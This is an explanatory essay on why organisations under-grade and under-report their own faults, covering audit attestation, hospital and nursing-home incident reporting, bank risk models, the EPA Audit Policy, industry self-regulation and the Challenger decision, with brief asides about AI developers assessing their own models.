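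An earlier study by the same team makes it harder to attribute the results entirely to recent attestations or low revenue. The study, which McCallen and colleagues described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, compared companies on either side of the old $75 million line from 2004 to 2015 and again found no evidence that attestation made accounts more reliable. Exempt companies disclosed slightly more control problems than companies facing the audit, and their disclosures predicted later corrections at least as well. McCallen and colleagues take this as a sign that companies facing the audit put more work into their controls. The finding also counts against the idea that managers left to themselves report nothing.

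In that study, companies subject to attestation paid about 50% more in audit fees and had overheads about 25% higher. GAO found a smaller increase among 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023, whose median audit fee rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. One audit committee member told GAO that the hours auditors spent testing controls at a company had risen from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024.

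GAO's evidence on quality is weaker than its evidence on fees. It looked at 100 corrections of published accounts from 2022 and 2023. Among exempt companies, 41 of 56 (73%) cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, against 26 of 44 (59%) of the others. With so few companies, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. GAO also reproduces SEC figures on how often different groups had to make material corrections:

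| Group of companies | Auditor attestation required? | Average share making a material correction each year, 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest, excluding emerging growth companies | No | 2.5% |
| Emerging growth companies | No | 4.0% |
| Middle-sized ($75 million to $700 million in public hands) | Yes | 2.7% |
| Largest ($700 million or more) | Yes | 1.5% |

The smallest companies did no worse than the middle-sized ones that had an auditor's opinion. The high rate among emerging growth companies may be due more to their youth than to the exemption. GAO had reported in 2013 that exempt companies generally corrected their accounts more often, but that comparison also mixed the effects of attestation and size.

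McCallen and colleagues have the better evidence on the average small company, because they compare companies that differ little except in whether the rule applies to them. Their studies provide less evidence about the few companies with serious hidden faults, which are the ones Congress wrote the requirement for. Ge and colleagues study those companies directly, but their method is less certain.

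The disagreement has become more important since May 2026, when the SEC proposed to require attestation only of companies with at least $2 billion of publicly held shares and five years of public reporting. According to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*, the SEC estimates that about 81% of reporting companies would then be exempt, although they make up only 6.5% of the market by value of publicly held shares. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors, cites another SEC estimate that about 60% of the companies that now need an attestation would no longer need one.

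The SEC argues that the newly exempt companies are larger and better established than those already exempt, and that analysts, journalists and big investors watch them more closely. It concedes in a footnote that such companies may have good controls partly because auditors have been attesting to them. The law professor George Georgiev (2026) objected in a comment letter that Congress had meant the exemption for young companies to be temporary, and that the proposal would make it the permanent default.

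### Harm that hospitals did not record

Hospitals seldom have anyone in the auditor's position. They rely largely on incident reporting systems, in which staff report harm to patients. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services tested these systems in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Clinicians working for the inspector general read the records of a sample of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, and listed the cases in which care had harmed them. The inspector general then checked with the hospitals and found that their own systems had missed most of these cases. In 2025 the same office repeated the exercise with later patients and found that hospitals had still missed a large share of the harm.

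The reviewers had found the harm in the hospitals' own records. Staff had usually written down the fall, the infection or the bad reaction to a drug, but nobody had filed it as an incident. Often they saw it as a known side effect or an ordinary complication, and they reserved the reporting system for obvious mistakes. The fault was therefore partly in the standard, because nurses and doctors had a narrower idea of harm than the reviewers did.

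Even this comparison makes the hospitals look better than they are, since the reviewers could not find harm that nobody had written down. A hospital with few incident reports may be safe, or it may be failing to notice harm. If a new manager persuades staff to report more, the hospital will look more dangerous just as it begins to see its faults. A hospital that wants a better estimate could copy the inspector general and have someone read a random sample of its patients' records every month. The estimate would then not depend on whether a tired nurse files a report at the end of a shift.

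### How banks graded their own risks

Bank regulation provides a better test of self-grading, because the grades can be checked against what happens later. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders bear the first losses. The international rules known as Basel II let large banks use their own estimates of risk to calculate how much capital they needed, once a supervisor had approved the model behind those estimates.

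The basic rule required a bank to hold capital equal to 8% of a loan multiplied by its risk weight. A $100 million loan with a risk weight of 100% needed $8 million of capital. If the bank's model put the weight at 50%, the loan needed $4 million, and the bank could use the other $4 million to support more lending. A bank that graded its borrowers as safer saved money immediately, but might not learn for years whether the grade was accurate.

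Germany introduced the system in stages, and Behn, Haselmann and Vig used this in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). Banks moved their loan portfolios to the new approach one at a time, so for some years the capital a bank had to hold depended on its own estimates for only some of its loans. Where the estimates determined capital, they were too low compared with the defaults that followed, and the understatement was greater at banks that had more to gain from it. Poor modelling alone would not explain that pattern. In an earlier version of the paper, the three economists also reported that banks charged higher interest on the loans they had graded as safe, which suggests that someone in the bank knew the real risk.

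Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared banks' risk estimates with each other instead of waiting for defaults. Large American companies often borrow from a group of banks that share a single loan, and each bank estimates the chance that the borrower will default. Since the borrower is the same, the estimates should be similar. Banks that were short of capital, and so most needed low estimates, tended to give lower ones than the others in the group. Their estimates were also less closely related to the interest they charged. This method shows which banks were more optimistic than their peers, but it would miss any optimism that all of them shared.

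Banks also grade the risk of their trading. A bank states its value at risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Over a year of 250 trading days, it should lose more than that on two or three days. If daily results follow a normal curve and the bank understates the figure by a fifth, it should lose more than the stated amount on about eight days. Outsiders can therefore check the bank's accuracy, and perhaps its honesty, by counting the days when losses exceed the figure.

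*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that when a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its own stated limit more often in the following quarter. The pattern was strongest when the whole financial system was under strain. Markets are more volatile at such times, so a model fitted to calmer months would understate risk even if nobody intended it to. The paper's test for distinguishing deliberate understatement from honest error relies on the Basel penalty for exceeding the limit, which stays flat for the first few breaches in a year and then rises. This changes how much a bank gains by understating its risk. Banks' reporting changed with that incentive, as it would if the understatement were deliberate.

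Supervisors had approved these models in advance and could check the results afterwards, but the banks still understated their risks, and understated them more when they were short of capital. An organisation estimating the risk of a rare disaster has no such count of bad days to check its estimate against. NASA's managers could play down the risk of a booster failure because the shuttle had flown far too few times to prove them wrong.

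### Why honest people grade generously

Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that lying is usually the wrong explanation for findings like these. They wrote about auditors, who are paid by the companies they audit, but their argument applies to anyone who judges something they have a stake in.

Moore and colleagues think that an auditor's interest in pleasing the client biases the audit opinion while the auditor is still forming it. The usual economic account instead assumes that the auditor knows the right answer and decides whether to report it, weighing the client's favour against the risk of punishment. On Moore and colleagues' view, people readily accept evidence for a welcome conclusion and look for flaws in evidence against it. They do this without noticing, and end up sincerely believing what suits them. Moore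 and colleagues call the gradual process "moral seduction". An auditor lets a small doubtful item pass one year, and a slightly larger one looks acceptable beside it the next. Objecting then would mean admitting that the earlier decision was wrong.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) shows self-serving bias in people with nothing to hide. Pairs of participants read the same file on a real road-accident lawsuit. One played the injured plaintiff and the other the defendant, and each privately guessed what the judge had awarded. Plaintiffs guessed higher than defendants, even though participants could earn money for an accurate guess. The gap was much smaller when participants learned their roles only after reading the file. This suggests that the bias arose largely during the reading, and that participants who knew their side from the start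 could not simply correct for it afterwards.

This fits the disagreements over financial controls quite well. Whether a deficiency leaves a "reasonable possibility" of a large error is a matter of judgement, and a stake in the answer can sway that judgement. This fits the banks less well, because if a bank charges a borrower extra for risk but tells its supervisor that the risk is low, at least part of the bank sees the risk realistically. But different people usually set the price of a loan and build the model that determines its capital. Each group could believe its own figure, and the bank would understate its risk without anyone lying.

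Heavier penalties may deter a manager who is hiding a weakness, but they do little to change the mind of one who sincerely thinks it is minor. Setting the grading rules before anyone sees the results helps more in that case, as does having someone without a stake grade the same evidence separately. AI developers face this problem when they decide whether their own test results show that a model is too dangerous to release. Telling people to be objective is the easiest remedy but probably the least effective, because most people think they already are.

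## Why organisations report or hide their own violations

A company that finds a serious fault and grades it honestly still has to decide whether to tell anyone outside. If it has broken the law, telling the regulator may bring a fine it would otherwise have escaped. Regulators therefore often offer smaller penalties to organisations that report themselves. Economists have worked out when that offer should work, and a long-running American pollution policy provides a test.

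### When it pays to report

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models a regulator that can inspect only some of the people it regulates. Violators who keep quiet pay the full fine only if they are inspected, so on average they pay the fine multiplied by the chance of inspection. They will report themselves if the reduced fine for self-reporting is no higher than that average.

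This leaves out the cost of putting the fault right. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, credits a 1999 paper by the economist Robert Innes with adding it. Call the reduced fine r, the repair cost k, the full fine F and the chance of getting caught p. A company that reports pays r + k. A company that keeps quiet pays nothing if it is lucky, but has to pay both the fine and the repair if it is not. It should therefore report when

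r + k < p(F + k)

Suppose the full fine is $1 million, the reduced fine is $20,000 and the repair costs $40,000.

| Chance of getting caught | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $60,000 | $20,800 |
| 5% | $60,000 | $52,000 |
| 10% | $60,000 | $104,000 |

The company gains by reporting once the chance of detection rises above about 5.8%. At 2%, even a full pardon would not make reporting worthwhile, because the repair alone costs almost twice as much as the expected cost of staying silent. Self-reporting therefore depends on inspection, and a regulator that stops inspecting can't make up for it with leniency.

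Kaplow and Shavell reach the same conclusion by a different argument. In their model, the optimal probability of inspection is always above zero, because without inspections nobody would report unless the reduced fine were also zero, and a fine of zero deters no one. But self-reporting can reduce the number of inspections needed. Suppose a regulator inspects one in ten of 1,000 factories. If 200 factories report that they have broken a rule, the regulator needs to inspect only one in ten of the other 800, or 80 factories instead of 100. A factory considering whether to stay silent still faces the same risk of inspection.

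To encourage reporting without encouraging violations, the reduced fine for companies that report themselves has to stay close to the fine they would expect, on average, if they stayed silent. With a full fine of $1 million and a 10% chance of inspection, that is $100,000. If the regulator charges only $20,000, more companies will report, but breaking the rule also becomes cheaper. Innes found that a generous offer can lead companies to take less care to avoid violations.

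Companies also have a third option, included in Stafford's model, which is to repair the fault and say nothing. If nobody can detect the fault afterwards, this costs the company in the example only $40,000, which is cheaper than reporting however small the reduced fine is. Reporting is better only if documents or witnesses could still reveal the old violation, and with these figures the chance of that would have to be above 2%. An AI developer that has fixed a faulty safeguard faces much the same choice about whether, and how soon, to disclose what went wrong.

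### Choosing not to look

Pollution rules are so technical that a company often doesn't know whether it has broken them. Occidental Petroleum estimated that at four plants in Texas it had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks, which produced between 4 and 7 million pieces of data. A company that skips the monitoring will not know about its leaks, and *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) explains why it may prefer not to know.

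The main example is the Coors Brewing Company, which carried out a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. The state's health department would never have known about the violations if Coors had not disclosed them, but it used the disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines.

An investigation also makes it more likely that the regulator will find out without the company's help, because it produces documents and leaves employees who know the results. In one of Pfaff and Sanchirico's illustrations, the chance of detection is 30% for a company that has investigated and 15% for one that hasn't. To see what this does, take a leak that causes $300,000 of harm, would cost $200,000 to repair and carries a fine of $1 million:

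- A company that has investigated expects to pay $300,000 in fines if it leaves the leak alone, so it spends $200,000 on the repair.
- A company that has not investigated expects to pay $150,000.

Looking for the leak would cost the company an extra $50,000, on top of the cost of the search. The public would be better off if the company looked, since a $200,000 repair would prevent $300,000 of harm. Doubling the fine for everyone would make not looking more expensive, but companies that had investigated would then expect to pay $600,000, and some would spend more on repairs than the harm justified.

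Pfaff and Sanchirico propose fining companies $1 million if they have investigated and $2 million if they haven't. Both kinds of company then expect to pay $300,000, so investigating no longer puts a company at a disadvantage. But the regulator seldom knows which companies have investigated, and every company would claim it had. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore suggest three kinds of evidence that the regulator could use instead.

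One is how the regulator discovered the violation. In their example, the regulator uses a revealing document in 70% of the cases where it catches a company that investigated, and in 20% of the cases where it catches one that didn't. It could fine a company one and a third times the harm if it found such a document and eight times if it didn't. (The article prints "one-third", but the sums only work with one and a third.) For the leak, the fines would be $400,000 and $2.4 million, and the expected fine would be $300,000 whether or not the company had investigated.

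Disclosing a violation is another sign that a company investigated it, since the company can't prove a violation that it hasn't investigated. Regulators already do something close to relying on this sign. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that companies might disclose their milder violations to distract attention from the serious ones. Relying on disclosure also saves less money than it seems to, because the regulator has to stay ready to inspect companies that disclose nothing.

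Their last proposal, "inverse negligence", adds a further fine if the regulator finds a violation that the company would have repaired had it known about it. This reverses the usual approach in criminal law, which punishes a company more if it knew about a harm and left it alone. The regulator would need a good idea of what repairs cost, which varies between industries and even between plants.

Many US states took a blunter approach and passed laws to protect companies that audit themselves. An audit privilege law keeps a company's audit documents out of court, and an immunity law waives penalties for violations that the company discloses and corrects. Oregon passed the first privilege law in 1993. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) reproduces a federal list from August 2001, when 25 states had a privilege law, 20 of those states also had immunity, and Rhode Island had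 immunity alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) called such laws "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take regulatory powers away from states that adopted them. Privilege makes it safer for a company to look for violations, but it also allows a company that finds a leak and does nothing to keep the evidence from people living nearby.

### The EPA's offer

The EPA made its own offer, usually called the Audit Policy, in December 1995 and revised it in 2000. An EPA fine has two parts. The economic benefit is what the company gained by breaking the rule, for example by not buying a filter, and the gravity component is the punishment on top. The policy waives the whole gravity component if the company meets certain conditions, of which these are the most important:

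- It found the violation through a systematic audit or a similar programme, and no law or permit required the check.
- It told the EPA within 21 days (10 days before 2000), and before anyone announced an inspection or a lawsuit.
- It corrected the violation within 60 days and took steps to prevent another.
- It had not committed the same or a closely related violation at that site in the previous three years.
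- The violation caused no serious harm and did not put people or the environment in imminent danger.

The EPA can still waive 75% of the gravity component of a company's penalty if the company finds the violation by chance. According to FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*, the revised policy also lets the EPA accept disclosures from one plant while inspectors are at another plant owned by the same company.

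The company always has to pay back whatever it gained by breaking the rule. Otherwise it could break a rule on purpose, keep the gain and then confess. The EPA also says it will not recommend criminal prosecution of those who act in good faith, provided there was no actual harm. But the policy is only a guideline for EPA staff, so a company that comes forward has no enforceable right to the discount.

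Few facilities have taken up the offer. Stafford counts 1,158 that disclosed a violation in 2001, or about one in 1,000 of those the EPA regulated. Some of the others had nothing to disclose, and some probably made repairs without telling anyone. But we would expect a low number anyway, given the reporting inequality. Stafford estimates that a typical site handling hazardous waste had a 1.87% chance of being inspected in the following year. With the fines and repair cost in the earlier example, staying silent would cost such a site about $19,000, compared with $60,000 for reporting.

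That calculation covers a single year. If the violation stayed visible for five years, with the same chance of inspection each year, the chance of at least one inspection would be about 9%, and reporting would be cheaper. So the offer should appeal more to companies with lasting faults, such as a missing permit, than to those with a brief spill that nobody noticed.

### What companies disclosed

Pfaff and Sanchirico's 2004 article compared 137 cases that companies disclosed under the Audit Policy from 1994 to 1999, containing about 3,400 violations, with cases that the EPA brought through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations in the disclosed cases and 17.0% of those in the enforcement cases. One telephone company, GTE, accounted for 600 of the disclosed violations, 511 of which concerned its failure to notify the authorities about batteries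 containing sulphuric acid.

Paperwork violations still dominated when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only the first violation in each case, which kept a few very large cases like this from distorting the totals. Paperwork faults might be serious, since firefighters need to know which chemicals are in a building, so they also compared the fines that the EPA had proposed before any discount. The average was $5,674 per violation under the Audit Policy, $17,800 in ordinary cases that the EPA handled itself and $527,236 in those that went to court.

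The ordinary cases are not a random sample of violations either, because inspectors look for the kinds of pollution they care most about. Paperwork violations may therefore make up more than 17% of all violations. The comparison still counts against the EPA's claim that the policy was a success, because companies were not disclosing the kinds of violations that its inspectors pursued.

The way the policy divides fines explains part of this. If the gravity component is a share x of the fine F, a company that reports pays the rest, (1 − x)F, while one that keeps quiet expects to pay pF, where p is the chance of getting caught. Repair costs aside, reporting is cheaper when x is greater than 1 − p, the chance of getting away with it. If the chance of getting caught is 5%, the gravity component has to make up more than 95% of the fine.

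Paperwork faults often meet this test because a company saves little by not filing a form. GTE's economic benefit was $52,264, while the gravity component, which the EPA waived, was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. By this rule, GTE gained from disclosure if it put its chance of getting caught above roughly 2%. A factory that has gone years without a proper filter may have saved a great deal, and the policy makes it pay back all of those savings even if it discloses. Raising every fine by the same proportion would not change the factory's decision, because both sides of the comparison would rise equally.

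Pfaff and Sanchirico could not test this properly because they knew how the fine was divided in only a few cases. They also suggest other explanations. Missing forms may be easier to find than leaks. A company that admits to illegal emissions may also be sued by people the emissions harmed, whereas a company that files a form late seldom faces a lawsuit once it has filed. The policy's own conditions must have some effect too, since they exclude violations that caused serious harm. By 2008 the EPA was apparently dissatisfied as well. According to SEJ, an association of environmental journalists, the agency announced two initiatives that August, hoping to get more disclosures of violations that were causing actual health and environmental problems.

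Companies may also disclose small violations to keep inspectors away from large ones. Stafford tested whether disclosure reduces inspections, using records of about 631,000 hazardous waste sites, of which 325 had disclosed a violation in 2001. For a typical site, disclosure cut the chance of an inspection in 2002 from 1.87% to 0.04%. For a typical site with a record of violations, it cut the chance from 15.33% to 0.08%.

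The exact sizes are uncertain because so few sites disclosed anything. Stafford also had to separate the effect of disclosure from sites' reasons for disclosing. She used state immunity laws to do this, assuming that they affect whether companies disclose but not whom inspectors visit. The direction of the effect is plausible, and it gives a company with something to hide a good reason to admit to filing a form late. But inspectors may also have been right to inspect less, since Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved afterwards.

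### Whether inspections lead to disclosure

If the theory is right, companies that expect an inspection should disclose more. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel report this pattern in *Turning Themselves In*, an early version of their article "Coerced Confessions". Facilities were more likely to use the Audit Policy if the EPA had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for closer scrutiny.

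Stretesky (2006), in *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, found instead that inspections and enforcement did not make disclosure more likely. He compared all 551 companies that had used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 chosen at random from those that had not used it but had been caught breaking an environmental law in the same period. He concluded that agencies like the EPA can do relatively little to increase disclosure.

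Stafford's results are closer to Short and Toffel's. Sites inspected in more of the previous five years were more likely to disclose a violation, and sites with no inspections in that time were less likely to. After she accounted for this history, an inspection in the same year made no clear difference.

The choice of comparison group could explain much of the disagreement. Companies often get caught because they were inspected, so Stretesky's comparison group had probably been inspected more than most companies. This could hide a real effect of inspections on disclosure. Suppose inspectors have recently visited 1,000 of 10,000 companies with violations, and 2% of the visited companies disclose their violations, compared with 1% of the rest. Then 20 + 90 = 110 companies disclose, and inspectors have visited 18% of them. If inspectors have visited 60% of the companies that get caught, inspections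 will appear to discourage disclosure, even though they doubled the disclosure rate.

On the other hand, every company in Stretesky's study had broken a rule, so each had something to disclose. Stafford compared the sites that disclosed violations with all other hazardous waste sites, many of which may have had nothing to disclose. Inspectors go more often to sites that handle more waste or have a worse record. These sites probably have more violations, so they might disclose more even if the inspections had no influence on them. The same objection may apply to Short and Toffel's result.

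The sceptical result is the weaker of the two, because Stretesky's comparison group is likely to hide the effect he was looking for. None of the studies shows how many disclosures an extra inspection would produce. To find out, the EPA could choose some sites at random for extra inspections and count the disclosures that followed, both there and at other plants with the same owner. Even this would not show what happens when inspections stop altogether, since every company in these studies had some reason to expect an inspection.

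The studies agree more about state laws. Stafford found that immunity laws increased disclosure and privilege laws did not, and Short and Toffel found some evidence that immunity laws increased it and none that privilege laws did. This makes sense, because immunity rewards a company for coming forward, while privilege only protects what it has written down. Privilege laws may still have worked, because their purpose was to get companies to look for violations, and these figures don't count companies that find a violation, fix it and tell no one.

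### Falls in nursing homes

Researchers can measure underreporting more directly when someone else also records the event. American nursing homes must report residents' falls that cause major injury, and the federal government uses these reports in the quality measures it publishes for families choosing a home. If the resident goes to hospital, the hospital bills Medicare. The nursing home has no part in writing that bill, so researchers can use it to check the home's report independently.

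Prachi Sanghavi and colleagues compared the two sets of records and found that nursing homes had failed to report a large share of the serious falls in the hospital bills. In 2025 the inspector general who had checked hospitals' incident reports made a similar comparison and again found many falls missing from the homes' reports.

The omissions need not be deliberate. The nurse who fills in the form may not know how badly the resident was hurt, or may have incomplete notes. Hospital bills can also contain mistakes. Whatever the reason, the figures can mislead, as hospitals' incident reports do. If one home has 10 serious falls and reports them all, while another of the same size has 15 and reports 6, families will think the second is safer.

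The government could discourage this more easily than the EPA can discourage hidden leaks. An unmeasured leak leaves no record, so an inspector has to find it. A fall that leads to a hospital stay is already in Medicare's files, and the government could compare those files with the reports from every home in the country without visiting any of them. Homes that left out such falls would then probably be caught, but they would still have little to lose unless a missing report led to a penalty or a worse rating.

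## Whether organisations correct what they find

A nursing home that reports every serious fall gives families an accurate count, but its residents are no safer until it fixes the causes, for example by repairing a loose handrail or hiring another night nurse. Repairs seldom leave a public record, so correction is hard to study directly. Researchers mostly compare the later performance of organisations that had looked for faults, or admitted them, with that of similar ones that hadn't.

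### After a company owns up

Companies that use the EPA's Audit Policy commit to correct the violations they disclose and to keep checking for more. Toffel and Short tested whether companies kept this promise, using a method detailed in a 2008 working paper. They matched each facility that had disclosed a violation with others in the same industry that had exactly the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. This gave them 688 facilities that had disclosed and about 19,300 that had not. They compared how the two groups changed from two years before the disclosure to five years after it.

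They measured performance by counting "one-time releases", which are toxic emissions that are not part of normal production, such as those from a burst tank. A plant that regularly checks its tanks and trains its staff should have fewer of them. Before disclosure, the facilities with data on releases averaged 1.7 a year. Afterwards, the number fell by about 0.35 a year, or 20%, relative to the matched facilities.

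| Facilities that disclosed | Change in one-time releases | Change in inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All | −20% | −17% |
| No violations or enforcement actions in the year of disclosure or the two years before | −23% | −23% |
| At least one violation or enforcement action in that time | −7%, could be chance | No clear change |

The improvement was clear only at facilities that already had clean records. The difference between these facilities and the others is less certain than it looks in the table, because chance would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time even if disclosure worked equally well for both groups.

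The facilities also reported their own releases. As with hospitals' incident reports, better checking could raise the count and hide some of the improvement, but a plant that has just admitted a violation might also underreport releases. Matching on past records also can't account for a new manager who discloses an old violation and replaces the tanks. The change of manager would then explain both the disclosure and the improvement.

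A signal still helps a regulator decide where to send inspectors, which was Toffel and Short's main interest. It separates good companies from bad ones only if bad ones find it too hard to fake. Most voluntary environmental programmes do not meet this condition. The EPA advertised WasteWise, for example, as free and let each company choose its own goals. Darnall and Sides (2008) reviewed such programmes and concluded that participants improved no more than non-participants. Admitting a violation is riskier than joining such a programme because it may lead to an inspection.

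In practice, disclosure led to fewer inspections, at least at facilities with clean records. Stafford estimated much larger reductions for hazardous waste sites, including those with past violations. The smaller estimates are more credible because they come from twice as many disclosures and a closely matched comparison group. They also suggest that regulators were not lenient toward plants with poor records.

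### Audits that changed little

Looking for faults does not always lead to improvement. In *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance*, Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) found no significant long-term effect of auditing on whether a Michigan factory that produced hazardous waste complied with the law or was inspected. Large factories and those under stricter rules were more likely to audit, and those with poor compliance records were less likely to.

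Michigan waives penalties for violations found in an audit only if the facility gives the state notice before the audit. The researchers used these notices to identify audits, but a notice does not show whether the audit took place or how thorough it was. If half the audits were superficial, the average effect would be about half that of a serious audit, and harder to detect.

Khanna and Widyawati (2011) reached a more favourable conclusion, finding better compliance with air pollution law at plants whose parent companies, all large listed firms, said they had an auditing programme. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2012), in *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, point out that both results can be right. Khanna and Widyawati measured auditing by the parent company's policy and looked at air pollution compliance in the same period as the auditing, while the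 other study measured auditing by what each plant did and looked at hazardous waste compliance over the long run.

The last difference may matter most. Evans and colleagues studied 171 companies that each owned several plants in Michigan. At 155 of them, either every plant had filed a notice or none had. Their estimate of the effect of auditing on compliance with air pollution law depended on whether they allowed for how companies make such decisions. A well-run company may both audit its plants and keep them in good order, and a comparison of plants would then attribute the effects of good management to auditing.

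The Michigan result contradicts the finding about disclosure less directly than it first seems. A plant that files a notice has only said that it will audit itself, whereas a plant that discloses a violation has done the audit, found a problem and reported it. We would expect more of the second plant because it has shown that its audits work.

### When companies keep their promises

Short and Toffel returned to these promises in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), which examines when facilities that had promised to police themselves actually did so. It uses data on facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to follow through if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment or had a history of poor compliance.

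Surveillance and threats work at different times. Inspectors who keep visiting can see whether a plant is still doing its audits two years later. A threat gives the plant a reason to promise whatever will make the threat go away, but that reason disappears once it has promised. Short and Toffel's own explanation is that explicit threats undermine managers' sense that they ought to comply. It may simply be that regulators threaten the plants they trust least, and those plants would have broken their promises anyway.

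Whichever is right, the finding is a problem for regulators, who reward disclosure by inspecting less even though facilities keep their promises better when inspections continue. A regulator that cuts inspections to save money could gradually make self-auditing less effective. The cuts are safest at plants with clean records, because those with poor records audit themselves less, show no clear improvement after disclosing and break their promises more often.

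### Chemical companies and nuclear plants

Companies can also watch each other. The American chemical industry tried this after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a well-run company could do little about its reputation by itself. In 1989 the industry's trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

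The programme had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices, but the codes did not specify what results companies had to achieve. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox read this as allowing a company to comply by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to verify it. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so. A member of its board described the approach as gentle persuasion with no force behind it.

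Some scholars expected this to work anyway, because chief executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers at meetings, new norms would spread, and engineers would exchange useful methods. Others predicted that bad performers would join in order to look like good ones. King and Lenox found more support for the second prediction. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join, and members then reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole was getting cleaner, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency.

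Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, accounted more carefully for companies' choice of whether to join. They compared members' plants with statistically similar plants owned by non-members from 1988 to 2001, and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. This is strong evidence against the early programme, though it depends on how well the statistical method removes other differences between members and non-members.

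In a companion study of industrial accidents, the same two economists found that membership made accidents less likely. The two results are compatible because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and may kill its own workers, so the company gains directly from better safety procedures, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

The industry later tightened the rules. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied to the research by saying that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that the research helped the programme improve. He thinks effective programmes have outside pressure behind them, from campaigners or the threat of regulation,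 and usually have third parties check compliance.

American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. INPO sends teams to every plant to watch how people work, and the teams include engineers on loan from other utilities. The teams grade each plant, and INPO presents the grades privately to the utilities' assembled chief executives.

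The standard account of why this worked is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees. The utilities were hostages because another serious accident anywhere in the country might have shut down every reactor, so each chief executive had a strong reason to care how the others ran their plants. Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that a whole industry often suffers when it fails to regulate itself. This was also true of chemicals, but the association had around 180 members with many different products, and a single accident was very unlikely to close them all.

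Financial and regulatory penalties also backed up the peer pressure. The industry's own insurer took account of INPO's grades, so a bad grade could be expensive, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could close a plant. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. The NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a damning letter about the company's management, and the company's top executives soon left. King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to reveal its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

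Reactors ran much more reliably in the decades after 1979, but the NRC also tightened its rules, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, which probably makes staff more candid, but it also makes the system harder to evaluate. Both INPO's reviewers and the NRC's inspectors missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

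### Getting used to a fault

The staff at Davis-Besse had seen traces of the leak for years. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the way people come to accept such signs the "normalisation of deviance". Engineers investigated the erosion of the space shuttle's O-rings, found a reason to think it tolerable, and then compared slightly worse damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original standard. The process resembles the "moral seduction" of auditors.

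Each safe return was much weaker evidence for the judgement than it seemed. Even with a 1 in 25 chance of disaster on every flight, NASA would have had a 38% chance of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger* without a loss.

Vaughan argues that NASA's managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. They followed the agency's procedures, and the contractor's engineers had certified the erosion as an acceptable risk on earlier flights. If she is right, removing the managers would not have solved the problem, as it might have if they had simply overruled the engineers. Her account benefits from hindsight, though. Engineers accept many small deviations that never cause harm, and an agency that stopped for all of them would never fly. Agreeing in advance on how much deviation to accept helps here too, provided that only someone outside the project can raise the limit.

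Chris Argyris, who studied how organisations learn, described a different failure, in which people see the fault but cannot talk about it. He blamed habits he called "defensive routines", which protect people from embarrassment or threat but also prevent anyone from dealing with the cause. In a 1977 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, he described a company that lost more than $100 million on a failed product. At least five people had known it was a failure six years before the company stopped making it.

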